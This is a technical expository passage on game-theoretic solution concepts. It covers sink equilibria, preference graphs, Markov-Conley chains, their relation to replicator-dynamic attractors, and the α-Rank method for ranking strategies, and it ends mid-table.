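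Under persistent random noise, play eventually leaves every chain component that is not a sink. Papadimitriou and Piliouras therefore want to define the outcomes of a game as its sink chain components. But some dynamical systems have infinitely many components, each leading to another, and no sink. Papadimitriou and Piliouras conjectured that this never happens in games. Biggar and Shames (2022), in *The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph*, proved the conjecture for the replicator dynamic.

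### Drawing the preference graph

Even when sink chain components exist, they can be hard to find, because play inside them may be chaotic and the space of mixed profiles has many dimensions. Papadimitriou and Piliouras therefore approximate these components with a finite graph, called the preference graph or, in many papers, the response graph. Its nodes are the game's pure profiles. An arrow runs from one profile to another if they differ in a single player's strategy and that player gets a higher payoff at the second.

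As an example, take Matching Pennies and give each player a third option, staying out. A player who stays out alone loses 2 and the other gets 0, but if both stay out, each gets 1:

| | Heads | Tails | Out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 0, −2 |
| Tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, −2 |
| Out | −2, 0 | −2, 0 | 1, 1 |

To draw the graph, go through the nine profiles and look for profitable switches, writing the row player's choice first:

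| Profile | Arrows lead to |
|---|---|
| Heads, Heads | Heads, Tails |
| Heads, Tails | Tails, Tails |
| Tails, Tails | Tails, Heads |
| Tails, Heads | Heads, Heads |
| Heads, Out | Heads, Heads; Heads, Tails; Out, Out |
| Tails, Out | Tails, Heads; Tails, Tails; Out, Out |
| Out, Heads | Heads, Heads; Tails, Heads; Out, Out |
| Out, Tails | Heads, Tails; Tails, Tails; Out, Out |
| Out, Out | none |

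A sink equilibrium is a set of profiles that can all reach one another along the arrows and that no arrow leaves. This game has two. One is the single profile where both players stay out, which is a pure Nash equilibrium. The other is the cycle through the four profiles of heads and tails. No arrow leaves the cycle, because a player who stays out alone loses 2, more than anyone loses by playing. The other four profiles are transient, since play leaves them and never returns. Papadimitriou and Piliouras illustrate their proposal with a game that has the same two kinds of sink.

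The game has three Nash equilibria. In the first, both players stay out. In the second, each player shows heads or tails with probability 1/2 each. In the third, each player stays out with probability 2/3 and shows heads or tails with probability 1/6 each. The third corresponds to no sink equilibrium and is as fragile as the even mixture in the coordination game. If the opponent stays out slightly more than 2/3 of the time, staying out becomes the better choice.

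The graph of Shapley's game has one sink equilibrium, the six-profile cycle. The three draws lie outside it because either player can gain by deviating from them. In *Preference graphs*, Biggar and Shames (2025) point out that the sink equilibrium is a sharper prediction than the Nash equilibrium, under which all nine profiles occur and a third of the rounds are draws.

When a single population plays a symmetric zero-sum game against itself, the graph is simpler. Its nodes are the strategies, and each arrow runs from the loser of a match to the winner. In biased Rock-Paper-Scissors and among the three Go programs, the arrows form a cycle, so all three strategies belong to the only sink equilibrium.

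### Where sink equilibria came from

Sink equilibria are older than the proposal to base outcomes on recurrence. Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta introduced them in *Sink Equilibria and Convergence* (2005) to study games such as auctions and network routing, in which players choose pure strategies and change them repeatedly. A pure Nash equilibrium may not exist in such games, and mixed strategies may be unrealistic. In their model, a randomly chosen player switches to a best response at each step. This random walk eventually enters a sink equilibrium and stays there.

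Goemans and colleagues used the price of sinking to measure how much players lose by acting separately. It is the highest total payoff the players could achieve divided by their long-run average total payoff in the worst sink equilibrium. The older price of anarchy uses the worst Nash equilibrium instead. They also constructed an n-player game in which the two measures differ sharply, with a price of anarchy close to 1 and a price of sinking of n.

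Each player in that game has one socially responsible strategy and several irresponsible ones. In any pure profile, some irresponsible strategy gives each player a higher payoff than the responsible one, though which one depends on the others' choices. If the others randomize, any particular irresponsible strategy seldom does better than the responsible one, so players in a Nash equilibrium mostly behave responsibly. Players who respond to the current profile, however, always find an irresponsible strategy that does better. In the version of Jordan's game described earlier, by contrast, the cycle gave much higher payoffs than the equilibrium. An evaluator therefore cannot assume in advance whether the equilibrium payoff is higher or lower than the payoff under the dynamics.

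Goemans and colleagues drew arrows only for best responses, while the preference graph includes every improvement, so the two graphs can have different sink equilibria. Biggar and Shames describe a 3×3 zero-sum game in which the preference graph has one sink equilibrium, a pure Nash equilibrium. If players play only best responses, a cycle of four profiles becomes a second sink, because the players never take the smaller improvements that lead out of it. Biggar and Shames also cite a study by Amiet and colleagues of games with random payoffs. When a pure equilibrium existed, a random walk that could take any improvement was very likely to reach it, whereas a walk limited to best responses was likely to get stuck in a cycle.

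### Markov-Conley chains

A sink equilibrium is a set of profiles, but ranking strategies also requires knowing how much time play spends in each profile. Papadimitriou and Piliouras therefore add a random walk on the set, which they call a Markov-Conley chain. It is a Markov chain, so the probabilities of the next step depend only on the current profile.

Omidshafiei and colleagues have the walk stay at the current profile with some probability and otherwise move to a profile where the player who switches does at least as well. All strict improvements are equally likely, whatever their size. Switches that leave the player's payoff unchanged all have the same, lower probability. Papadimitriou and Piliouras also suggest starting with equal probabilities, but they allow other rules, such as choosing the probabilities so that the walk's long-run distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

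In the example with the option to stay out, one Markov-Conley chain remains at the profile where both players are out. The other cycles through the four profiles of heads and tails and spends a quarter of its time at each. In Shapley's game, the chain spends a sixth of its time at each of the six profiles in its cycle. These shares are definite only because the chain omits the ever-longer pauses that keep the replicator dynamic's averages from converging.

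Papadimitriou and Piliouras draw arrows only for strict gains, while Omidshafiei and colleagues also draw arrows both ways between profiles with equal payoffs. Measured payoffs rarely tie exactly, but the choice can matter greatly when they do. In the Kohlberg–Mertens game, strict arrows give six sink equilibria, one for each pure Nash equilibrium. Adding arrows for ties gives a single sink equilibrium made up of all eight profiles other than ZZ. It includes XY and YX, which are not Nash equilibria. Play can move from YY to YX, for example, because the column player loses nothing by switching to X. The second convention fits the replicator dynamic better, because the dynamic is at rest everywhere between two tied profiles and small disturbances can move play in either direction.

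### What the chains have in their favour

Every finite game has at least one Markov-Conley chain. A search for one can start at any profile and follow the arrows. If play can reach a profile from which it cannot return, the search continues from there. Since the number of profiles is finite, the search eventually reaches a set that play cannot leave. The proof uses neither mixed strategies nor a fixed-point theorem.

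Finding all the chains is also fast. A computer draws the arrows by comparing payoffs in the table, then searches the graph in time proportional to the number of nodes and arrows. No two chains share a profile, so there are at most as many chains as profiles. There is probably no comparably fast method for finding Nash equilibria of general-sum games.

The speed depends on having the whole payoff table, which grows quickly with the number of players. A game with twenty players who each have two strategies has over a million pure profiles. Goemans and colleagues show that finding a sink equilibrium is PLS-complete for a class of games with short descriptions, and that some of these games have profiles from which every best-response path to a sink equilibrium is exponentially long.

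Multiplying one player's payoffs by a positive number or adding a constant to them does not change the direction of any comparison, so the arrows and their probabilities stay the same. Nash equilibria share this property, but Markov-Conley chains also stay the same under some changes that would move a mixed equilibrium. In the game with the option to stay out, raising the payoff when both stay out from 1 to 100 leaves every arrow in place but changes the third Nash equilibrium, so that players stay out only about 2% of the time.

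Markov-Conley chains agree with pure Nash equilibrium where pure Nash equilibrium is an obvious answer. If no player gains or ties by switching, the profile is a chain by itself. In a potential game without ties, every arrow raises the potential, so no path can return to its start and every sink equilibrium is a single profile. The Markov-Conley chains are then exactly the pure Nash equilibria. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025), in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, describe sink equilibria as a generalization of pure equilibrium that differs from Nash's. Both exist in every game, but Nash's concept lets each player randomize separately, while a sink equilibrium is a set of pure profiles.

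Papadimitriou and Piliouras also describe a learning process that almost surely ends up at a sink equilibrium. It is multiplicative weights with two additions: random noise disturbs the players' probabilities, and at a pure profile a randomly chosen player shifts a little probability to a randomly chosen strategy. The noise follows a bell curve, so it occasionally produces large jumps. Papadimitriou and Piliouras acknowledge that their result relies on these rare jumps and that a version with small, bounded noise would be more realistic.

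### How the chains relate to chain components

The graph uses only pure profiles and the direction of payoff differences, so it needs a link to the continuous dynamic it replaces. Omidshafiei and colleagues link it to the replicator dynamic. They call a sink chain component asymptotically stable if paths that start close enough to it stay close and eventually converge to it. They prove that every asymptotically stable sink chain component contains at least one Markov-Conley chain, and that every Markov-Conley chain lies in exactly one chain component. Since a game has finitely many Markov-Conley chains, it also has finitely many asymptotically stable sink chain components.

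The main steps of the argument are:

1. When only one player is mixing, and only between two strategies, the replicator dynamic moves that player towards the better one. Play therefore follows the arrow between the two pure profiles. Near the end of the arrow, a small nudge starts play along the next one.
2. All the profiles in a sink equilibrium can therefore reach one another with small nudges, which puts them in the same chain component.
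3. The replicator dynamic conserves volume in log-odds coordinates, so it cannot squeeze a whole region of fully mixed profiles into a stable set among them. A stable component must include some profiles in which at least one strategy is absent.
4. Without the absent strategies, the players are in a smaller game with the same dynamic. Repeating the argument leads to smaller and smaller games and finally to a pure profile.
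5. From that profile, the arrows lead to a sink equilibrium. Small nudges cannot take play out of a sink chain component, so the whole sink equilibrium lies inside it.

Papadimitriou and Piliouras had stated a similar theorem for game dynamics in general, without a proof. According to Biggar and Shames, that version does not always hold, but every sink chain component of the replicator dynamic contains a sink equilibrium, whether or not the component is asymptotically stable. They also show that if all of a game's pure profiles can reach one another along the arrows, every mixed profile is chain recurrent. Matching Pennies is such a game, and the result holds for any payoffs that give the same arrows.

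The theorem leaves open whether each component contains only one chain, and Biggar and Papadimitriou have since found games in which components and chains do not match one to one.

### Choosing among several chains

Two-player zero-sum games have exactly one sink equilibrium, but other games may have several. Omidshafiei and colleagues acknowledge this, but they write that the coordination game has five Markov-Conley chains, when five is the number of its chain components. By their definition, the game has only two Markov-Conley chains, one where both players choose A and one where both choose B. The other three components don't qualify, because the two mismatched profiles have arrows leading out of them and the even mixture is not a pure profile, so it isn't in the graph.

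The two chains don't give a single ranking, since one favours A and the other favours B. Papadimitriou and Piliouras propose describing a game by a probability distribution over its chains, based on where play is likely to end up from a random starting point. If every starting mixture in the coordination game is equally likely, the replicator dynamic reaches each match half the time.

For the game with the option to stay out, a random walk on the graph gives a simple estimate. Suppose the walk is equally likely to start at each of the nine profiles and chooses evenly among the available improvements. It starts in the cycle with probability 4/9 and with both players out with probability 1/9. In the remaining 4/9 of cases, one of its three possible moves leads to both players being out and the other two lead to the cycle. The walk therefore ends in the cycle about 74% of the time and with both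 players out about 26% of the time.

These figures depend on the assumed starting point, and an evaluator may have no evidence for that assumption. A group that starts with everyone staying out will remain there, whatever the average over all starting points is. α-Rank removes this dependence by adding rare mutations that can move a population from one chain to another.

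## How well the preference graph predicts where learning ends up

An evaluator can find a game's sink equilibria quickly, but these equilibria describe long-run behaviour only if learners end up there. Researchers usually test this against the attractors of the replicator dynamic. An attractor is a minimal set of states that every path starting close enough to it converges to.

A sink equilibrium is a set of pure profiles, whereas attractors usually include mixtures too. The comparison therefore uses the span of the sink equilibrium, which is the set of all mixed profiles that give positive probability only to its pure profiles. In Matching Pennies, the span is the whole square of mixed profiles. In Shapley's game, it consists of the six edges between neighbouring profiles of the cycle. Only one player mixes on each edge, because if both did, they would sometimes draw, and the draws are outside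 the sink equilibrium.

### What the graph gets right

Biggar and Shames proved that every attractor of the replicator dynamic contains at least one sink equilibrium, together with its span. Since two attractors cannot overlap, a game has at most as many attractors as sink equilibria. Before this result, nobody knew whether the number of attractors was always finite.

In two-player zero-sum games, the preference graph exactly determines the attractor of the replicator dynamic. Biggar and Shames (2023) prove in *The Attractor of the Replicator Dynamic in Zero-Sum Games* that the span of the game's only sink equilibrium is the only attractor, and that every path that starts with all strategies in use converges to it.

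Even then, the attractor can include strategies that die out, as Biggar and Papadimitriou point out. For example, give the column player in Matching Pennies a third option, costly tails, which works like tails but includes a payment of 1 to the row player. The row player's payoffs are:

| | Heads | Tails | Costly tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Tails | −1 | 1 | 2 |

Costly tails always earns 1 less than tails, so under the replicator dynamic the ratio of its share to that of tails falls like e^(−t), and costly tails dies out from every interior start. But when both players show heads, the column player loses 1 and could break even by switching to costly tails, so the preference graph has an arrow from (heads, heads) to (heads, costly tails). Following the arrows can lead from any of the six profiles to any other, and the attractor is the whole space.

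The attractor is this large because an attractor must draw in all nearby paths at a common pace. If 1% of the column population initially uses costly tails and one member in a billion uses tails, the two shares take about 16 units of time to become equal. This time grows without limit as the initial share of tails shrinks.

If every available improvement is equally likely at each step, the Markov-Conley chain for this game spends 3/28 of its time, about 11%, at profiles with costly tails. A ranking based on the chain would therefore give credit to a strategy that is never worth playing.

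### The one-to-one conjecture

Biggar and Shames conjectured that each attractor contains exactly one sink equilibrium and that each sink equilibrium lies in an attractor. A stronger version is that the attractors are exactly the spans of the sink equilibria. They noted that a proof would greatly strengthen the case for α-Rank, which relies on sink equilibria as substitutes for attractors. Both versions hold in zero-sum games, in potential games, and for any sink equilibrium that is a subgame, meaning that it consists of all combinations of some subset of each player's strategies.

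In 2025, Biggar and Papadimitriou disproved both versions using what they call local sources. A local source is a state in the span of a sink equilibrium that repels play within some subgame extending beyond the span. In that subgame, every unused strategy would earn its player strictly more than those in use.

To see how play escapes from a local source, add a third strategy, C, to the coordination game:

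| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| C | 2, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |

Each profile lists the row player's choice first. No arrow leads to BA, because switching into it would lower the switching player's payoff. The other eight profiles can all reach one another because they lie on two loops that share AC and CC. One loop runs AB, BB, BC, CC, AC and back to AB, and the other runs AC, AA, CA, CB, CC and back to AC. These eight profiles form the only sink equilibrium, and its span contains no mixture that includes BA.

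Now suppose both players use only A and B. At AB each player earns 0 and could earn 1 by switching, so AB is a local source. If only one player switches, play reaches AA or BB and stays in the span. Under the replicator dynamic, however, both players can shift at once:

1. Let x and y be the row and column players' probabilities of A, and start close to AB, at x = 0.99 and y = 0.01. BA then has probability (1 − x)y = 0.0001.
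2. Because x + y = 1, the equations for the coordination game reduce to dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2x), and y remains equal to 1 − x.
3. x therefore falls towards ½ while y rises towards ½. At the even mixture, BA has probability ¼.

Starting closer to AB only delays the escape, so the span is not an attractor. The attractor must also include the even mixture of A and B and the path that leads to it. The graph does not show this path because each arrow represents one player changing strategy while the other's strategy stays fixed.

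This example refutes only the stronger version of the conjecture. A small nudge from the even mixture can send play to AA or BB, both of which belong to the same sink equilibrium.

### Two sink equilibria, one attractor

Biggar and Papadimitriou refute the weaker version with a three-player game in which two players have three strategies and the third has two. The escape takes place in a subgame where each player chooses 0 or 1. All three players earn 1 each if an odd number of them choose 1, and nothing otherwise.

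From 000, any player gains by switching to 1, so the arrows lead to 100, 010 and 001. They stop there because another switch would make the number of 1s even. They never reach 111, although everyone would earn 1 there too. In the full game, arrows through the remaining strategies lead back to 000, which makes 000 part of a sink equilibrium. The profile 111 belongs to a different one.

If all three players choose 1 with the same probability w, the replicator equation becomes

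dw/dt = w(1 − w)(2w − 1)².

The right-hand side is zero at w = 0, ½ and 1 and positive everywhere else. Play that starts just above 0 rises towards ½, and after a small upward nudge it continues to 1. Any attractor that contains 000 must therefore also contain 111. Since every attractor contains a sink equilibrium and no two attractors overlap, the game has only one attractor.

The route between the two sink equilibria is narrow. If the players start close to 000 with different probabilities of choosing 1, the player with the highest probability passes ½ first. The other two then do better with 0, and play ends at 100, 010 or 001, inside the first sink equilibrium. Even along the exact diagonal, play slows down near ½ and needs about 1/δ units of time to move away after a nudge of size δ. The definition of an attractor doesn't depend on how unlikely or slow a route is, so a real population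 could stay in the first sink equilibrium for a very long time. The counterexample disproves an exact correspondence, but it is weaker evidence against using sink equilibria as an approximation.

The same construction cannot work with two players. If a two-player game has one profile whose arrows all point out and another whose arrows all point in, a path of arrows always leads from the first to the second. Biggar and Papadimitriou instead join several copies of a small game in which one player has two strategies and the other has three. This small game has two mixed fixed points. Exactly one is a Nash equilibrium, and a path runs to it from the other. The sizes of the payoffs determine which fixed point is the equilibrium. With suitable payoffs, the paths link up and lead from one sink equilibrium to another.

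### A condition that restores the match

A 2×2 subgame can contain a local source only if exactly three of its four profiles belong to the sink equilibrium. Biggar and Papadimitriou call such a subgame a cavity. Each cavity has one profile diagonally opposite the one outside the sink equilibrium, and from there each player could gain or lose by switching alone to their other strategy in the subgame. The sink equilibrium is pseudoconvex if the two players' gains add up to zero or less in every cavity.

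In the example with strategy C, strategies A and B form a cavity. The profile opposite BA is AB, where each player would gain 1 by switching, so the total is 2 and the game fails the test. In one cavity of Shapley's game, the row player chooses Rock or Paper and the column player chooses Rock or Scissors. The outside profile is the draw with two Rocks, and the opposite profile is Paper against Scissors. There, the row player would gain 1 by switching to Rock, and the column player would lose 1 by doing so. The total is 0, and the other cavities give the same result, so Shapley's game just passes.

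Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that in two-player games the span of every pseudoconvex sink equilibrium is an attractor. The proof tracks the probability of each pure profile, which is the product of the players' probabilities for their parts of it. When quantities are multiplied, their growth rates add, so under the replicator dynamic a profile's probability grows at a rate equal to

Φ = Σᵢ (what player i would gain by switching alone to its part of that profile).

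Under pseudoconvexity, the total probability of the profiles outside the span shrinks when play is close to the span. The condition holds in all two-player zero-sum games and potential games. A program can check it by going through the 2×2 subgames, whereas searching directly for local sources may require checking mixtures in subgames of every size.

### Cycles

Pseudoconvexity depends on payoff sizes, so it can fail in games where the match still holds. If the row player's payoff for beating Scissors with Rock in Shapley's game rises from 1 to 2, the total in the cavity above becomes 2 − 1 = 1 and the test fails, although every arrow in the preference graph keeps its direction.

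In 2026, Biggar and Papadimitriou proved that if a sink equilibrium is a simple cycle, with exactly one arrow leaving each profile, its span is an attractor. The theorem holds for any number of players and any payoffs that produce those arrows, so it applies to the version of Jordan's game described earlier for every positive M, the payoff for playing tails against heads. Unlike the earlier proof for M of at least 7, it guarantees convergence only from starting points close to the cycle.

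The same paper gives a test for any cycle of profiles, including cycles with arrows leading out of them. The test uses best-response dynamics, a continuous version of fictitious play in which players always use the strategy with the highest running total of payoffs. Between switches, each strategy's total changes at a constant rate. The time until the next switch depends linearly on the totals, so a matrix converts the totals at one switch into the totals at the next. Multiplying the matrices for all the arrows in the cycle gives a single matrix, M, for one lap.

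Repeated laps multiply the totals by M again and again, so its largest eigenvalue eventually determines the growth. The cycle is stable if:

- one eigenvalue of M is real and larger in absolute value than all the others, and
- play that starts from its eigenvector follows the cycle and spends a positive amount of time at each profile.

The largest eigenvalue is the factor by which each lap eventually lengthens. It is about 10 in Shapley's game and 1 in Matching Pennies. In Matching Pennies, a small disturbance moves play permanently to a neighbouring loop, so no single loop is stable in this sense.

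The test runs in polynomial time. Biggar and Papadimitriou also prove that the same cycles are stable under the replicator dynamic. Once the running totals are far apart, the replicator dynamic puts almost all the probability on the strategy with the highest total, so the two dynamics nearly coincide.

Most stable cycles are not attractors. They attract play from a region of interior starting points, but play from some starting points with missing strategies moves away from them. A sink equilibrium may therefore be much larger than the cycle that play follows inside it. Finding a stable cycle is harder than testing whether a given cycle is stable, and it is unknown whether a polynomial-time method for finding one exists.

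### When payoff sizes decide

Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026), in *What Preferences Can—and Cannot—Predict in Multi-Agent Online Learning*, study how much the arrows alone determine under follow-the-regularized-leader in general, including the replicator dynamic. They prove that the pure profiles in any stable set must be closed under profitable deviations, meaning that no player can strictly gain by switching from one of these profiles to a profile outside the set. If a player could, play might start close to the profile that player gains by leaving, with the other players' running totals so lopsided that they hardly move. The better strategy would then build up a lead until the player switched to it, taking play out of the set.

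For subgames, closure is also sufficient if no payoffs tie. So if there are no ties and improving switches can lead from every profile to a pure Nash equilibrium, the replicator dynamic's attractors are exactly the pure equilibria, and the preference graph is enough to identify them. Abbadi and colleagues cite a result by Johnston and colleagues that this situation is typical in games with many players, few strategies each and at least one pure equilibrium.

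They are not enough in general. One counterexample is a game with three players who have two strategies each. Player 1 chooses front or back, player 2 left or right, and player 3 top or bottom. When player 3 chooses top, the other two face a game like Matching Pennies and mix evenly in equilibrium. If player 3 chooses top, she gets 1 when player 1 chooses back and 0 otherwise. If she chooses bottom, she gets 10 when the others choose front and left and 0 otherwise.

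Seven of the eight profiles form the sink equilibrium, and only "back, left, bottom" lies outside it. If player 3 starts at top while the other two mix evenly, the average payoff is ½ for top and 10/4 = 5/2 for bottom, so player 3 moves towards bottom. The other two stay close to their even mixture at first, so the probability of the outside profile rises and play leaves the span. The escape starts from states in which all strategies are in use and occurs under every version of follow-the-regularized-leader that the paper covers.

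Abbadi and colleagues propose a condition that uses payoff sizes, called resilience to aggregate deviations. In a game with any number of players, a set of profiles is resilient if the total Φ from every profile in the set to every profile outside it is zero or negative. Pseudoconvexity uses the same sum, but only for cavities in two-player games. If every total is strictly negative, the set's span is an attractor for a broad class of regularized dynamics, including the replicator. Under the replicator, the span is also an attractor when some totals are zero, as long as the set is closed even under switches that leave a player's payoff unchanged.

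The three-player game needs seven totals, because only one profile is outside. The table lists what each player would gain by switching alone to its part of "back, left, bottom". The last column recalculates the total with a prize of 1 instead of 10 for bottom:

| From | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Total | Total with prize 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front, left, top | −1 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
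| Front, right, top | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Back, right, top | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Back, left, top | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Front, left, bottom | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Front, right, bottom | 1 | −2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Back, right, bottom | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

With a prize of 10, one total is positive and the span is unstable. If the prize is 1 instead, no total is positive, so the span is an attractor of the replicator dynamic. The two games have the same preference graph, so any method that uses only the graph gives the same result for both.

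Resilience is sufficient for stability but not necessary. Abbadi and colleagues give an example of a closed subgame, which is always stable, that is not resilient because one player would lose 3 and the other would gain 5, for a total of 2. In Jordan's game, going from "heads, heads, tails" towards "all tails", player 1 would lose 1 and player 2 would gain M, for a total of M − 1. From "tails, tails, heads" towards "all heads", the total is 1 − M. One of these totals is positive unless M = 1, so the cycle is resilient only when M = 1, although the theorem on cycles shows that it is an attractor for every positive M. No known condition on the payoffs of pure profiles identifies all the stable sets.

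### Are local sources the only obstacle?

A local source always prevents the span of a sink equilibrium from being an attractor. It is less clear whether a span can fail to be an attractor without one. The abstract of Biggar and Papadimitriou's 2025 paper states that the absence of local sources is not sufficient for sink equilibria to match attractors, but the paper's closing section leaves open whether every unstable sink equilibrium must contain a local source.

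Abbadi and colleagues treat the positive answer as an open conjecture. Their three-player game has no pure profile that is a local source, which rules out a stricter conjecture about pure profiles. But the state where player 3 chooses top and the others mix evenly is a mixed local source, so the game is consistent with the original conjecture. Biggar and Papadimitriou corrected a claim in an earlier version of the paper.

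A positive answer would not immediately give evaluators a practical test, because local sources can be mixed profiles and are hard to find. Pseudoconvexity and resilience are easier to check, but a sink equilibrium that fails either test may still be stable.

### The chance of reaching each sink

When a game has several sink equilibria, an evaluator also needs to know how likely play is to reach each one. Papadimitriou and Piliouras proposed describing a game by these probabilities, and *Swim till You Sink* (Hakim, Milionis and colleagues, 2024) shows how to compute them from a given distribution of starting points.

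For pure starting points, they use a random walk on the preference graph. Unlike the Markov-Conley chain of Omidshafiei and colleagues, which makes all strict improvements equally likely, this walk chooses each improvement with probability proportional to the gain. If pᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from profile i to profile j, the chance hᵢ of ending in a given sink equilibrium satisfies

hᵢ = Σⱼ pᵢⱼhⱼ

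for every profile outside the sinks. It equals 1 inside the chosen sink and 0 inside the others.

In the version of Matching Pennies where players can also stay out, the walk with equally likely moves ended in the four-profile cycle about 74% of the time. This figure rises to 80% if the probability of each move is proportional to its gain. When the row player shows heads and the column player is out, the column player can gain 1 by showing heads or 3 by showing tails, and the row player can gain 1 by staying out, so the walk enters the cycle with probability 4/5. The probability is the same from the other three transient profiles. From a uniformly random starting profile, the walk ends in the cycle with probability 4/9 + (4/9)(4/5) = 80%, and with both players out 20% of the time.

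If the payoff when both stay out rises from 1 to 100, the chance of ending in the cycle drops to about 46%, while the equally likely walk still gives 74%. Using gains makes the estimate respond to a large incentive, but it also compares gains between players. Multiplying all the row player's payoffs by ten changes the probabilities, even though the arrows, the Nash equilibria and each player's preferences stay the same. The evaluator therefore needs a reason to treat both players' payoffs as being in the same units.

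Hakim and colleagues give a switch between equal payoffs a vanishingly small probability, because play drifts back and forth between the two tied profiles and takes a very long time to cross. If the walk can leave a group of profiles only through ties, it stays long enough to settle into its long-run distribution there before leaving. The algorithm therefore replaces the group with a single node and weights each exit by the share of time the walk spends at the profile where that exit starts. The walk can leave even a pure Nash equilibrium this way. The full calculation takes time that grows no faster than the number of arrows raised to the power 4/3.

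For mixed starting points, Hakim and colleagues estimate the distribution by simulation. They draw random starting mixtures, run a noisy version of the replicator dynamic several times from each, and average the results. Their experiments, run on a laptop, used random games with 2 to 12 players and 2 to 12 strategies each. They considered an estimate settled once it was within 1% of the final average in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. This criterion measures how much the estimate would change with more sampling, but it doesn't check the estimate against a known answer.

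The walk on the graph also never leaves a sink equilibrium once it enters one. In the three-player game with two sink equilibria and one attractor, a walk that enters the first sink stays there, although the replicator dynamic with small nudges can eventually move from there to the second.

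## α-Rank: scoring strategies by how long they persist

A game with several sink equilibria has several Markov-Conley chains and no single ranking. α-Rank solves this by occasionally letting a worse strategy replace a better one, so that play can move between chains. Omidshafiei and colleagues adapted the method from biologists' models of finite populations, in which a new strategy appears by mutation and then spreads or dies out. A profile's score is the share of time the populations spend there in the long run.

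### One mutant at a time

Each player in the game has a population of m individuals, and each individual uses one strategy. At each step, the model picks two individuals at random from the same population. If the first uses strategy σ and the second uses τ, the first copies the second with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−α(f(τ) − f(σ)))),

where f(τ) and f(σ) are the two strategies' payoffs against whatever the other populations are using. The ranking intensity α controls how much payoffs matter. If τ earns 1 more than σ, the chance of copying it is 50% at α = 0, 73% at α = 1 and 99.995% at α = 10. Individuals can also copy in the wrong direction. At α = 1, someone with the better strategy would adopt the worse one 27% of the time.

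Individuals occasionally mutate, which means they switch to a random strategy. Without mutations, every population would end up with a single strategy and keep it forever. The model assumes that mutations are so rare that each mutant's strategy either takes over its population or dies out before the next mutation in any population. Omidshafiei and colleagues use a 2006 theorem by Fudenberg and Imhof to justify leaving out the brief periods when a population contains two strategies.

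If a mutant's strategy earns exactly as much as the residents' and happens to take over a population of 50, the takeover lasts about 4,800 steps on average. Mutations must therefore be much less frequent than once every 4,800 steps.

This assumption simplifies the calculation. Each population almost always has a single strategy, so the state of the whole system is a pure profile. A mutant's opponents all use the same strategies, so its payoff is a single entry in the payoff table. But the model describes the system poorly if developers release new agents faster than users settle on the old ones, because many strategies then coexist.

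### The chance of taking over

Suppose j of the m individuals use the mutant strategy τ and the rest use σ, and let u = f(τ) − f(σ) be the mutant's advantage. The chance that τ takes over follows in five steps:

1. The number of mutants rises by one if the first individual uses σ, the second uses τ and the first copies the second. This has probability [j(m − j) / (m(m − 1))] × 1/(1 + e^(−αu)).
2. The number falls by one with probability [j(m − j) / (m(m − 1))] × 1/(1 + e^(αu)).
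3. A fall is therefore e^(−αu) times as likely as a rise, whatever j is.
4. Let hⱼ be the chance that τ eventually takes over from j mutants. This chance must equal its own expected value one step later, which gives hⱼ₊₁ − hⱼ = e^(−αu)(hⱼ − hⱼ₋₁).
5. Since h₀ = 0, the successive increases are h₁, h₁e^(−αu), h₁e^(−2αu) and so on. There are m of them, and they must add up to hₘ = 1.

Summing this geometric series gives the fixation probability, the chance that a single mutant's strategy takes over the whole population:

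ρ(u) = h₁ = (1 − e^(−αu)) / (1 − e^(−mαu)).

If u = 0, all m increases are equal and the probability is 1/m. With 50 individuals and α = 0.1, a mutant has a 9.6% chance of taking over if it earns 1 more than the residents, a 2% chance if it earns the same, and a 0.07% chance if it earns 1 less. Even a mutant that earns more than the residents usually dies out, because chance can eliminate it while it has few copies.

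Dividing the formula for an advantage by the formula for an equal disadvantage gives

ρ(u) / ρ(−u) = e^((m−1)αu).

Harmful takeovers therefore become exponentially rarer as α, the population or the loss grows, but they never become impossible.

### From takeovers to scores

When a mutation occurs, it is equally likely to be any change of one population's strategy. If player k has |Sₖ| strategies, there are Σₖ(|Sₖ| − 1) possible changes. The probability of moving from profile i to a profile j that differs in one player's strategy is therefore

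Cᵢⱼ = ρ(uᵢⱼ) / Σₖ(|Sₖ| − 1),

where uᵢⱼ is what that player gains by the change. Profiles that differ in two or more players' strategies have Cᵢⱼ = 0, and the remaining probability is the chance of staying at i. These numbers form the transition matrix C, in which one step corresponds to one mutation.

The stationary distribution π gives the long-run share of time that play spends in each profile and satisfies πⱼ = Σᵢ πᵢCᵢⱼ. If α and the payoffs are finite, every fixation probability is positive. Play can then get from any profile to any other by changing one player's strategy at a time, so the stationary distribution is unique and does not depend on the starting profile.

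The full method has four steps:

1. Build the payoff table from match records or simulations.
2. Choose a large α and compute C.
3. Solve for π.
4. Rank the profiles by their shares of π.

In a symmetric two-player game, a single population plays against itself, so the states are the agents and each agent gets its own score. With separate populations, each profile gets a score instead. To rank one player's strategies, an evaluator then has to add up, for each strategy, the scores of all the profiles that contain it.

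The single-population version compares the payoff a mutant earns against a resident with the payoff the resident earns against the mutant. In a zero-sum game, the second payoff is the negative of the first, so the advantage u is twice the winning margin. If individuals instead compared their average payoffs against the whole population, u would be almost exactly the margin, and α would have to be about twice as large to give the same result.

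This comparison also ignores what a strategy earns against itself. If matching on A in the coordination game earned each player 2 and matching on B earned each 1, a single population would spend half its time at each strategy, because an A player and a B player who meet both earn 0. With two populations, A would score higher.

### Biased Rock-Paper-Scissors with 50 individuals

With one population, the advantages in the biased game are twice the winning margins: 1 for Paper over Rock, 2 for Rock over Scissors and 0.2 for Scissors over Paper. At α = 1, Paper takes over from Rock with probability 1 − e^(−1) = 0.632, Rock from Scissors with probability 0.865, and Scissors from Paper with probability 0.181. In the reverse direction, Paper takes over from Scissors with probability about 0.00001, and the other two takeovers each have a probability below one in a billion.

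A mutant in a population with three strategies has two possible new strategies, so each transition probability is half the fixation probability:

| From | To Rock | To Paper | To Scissors |
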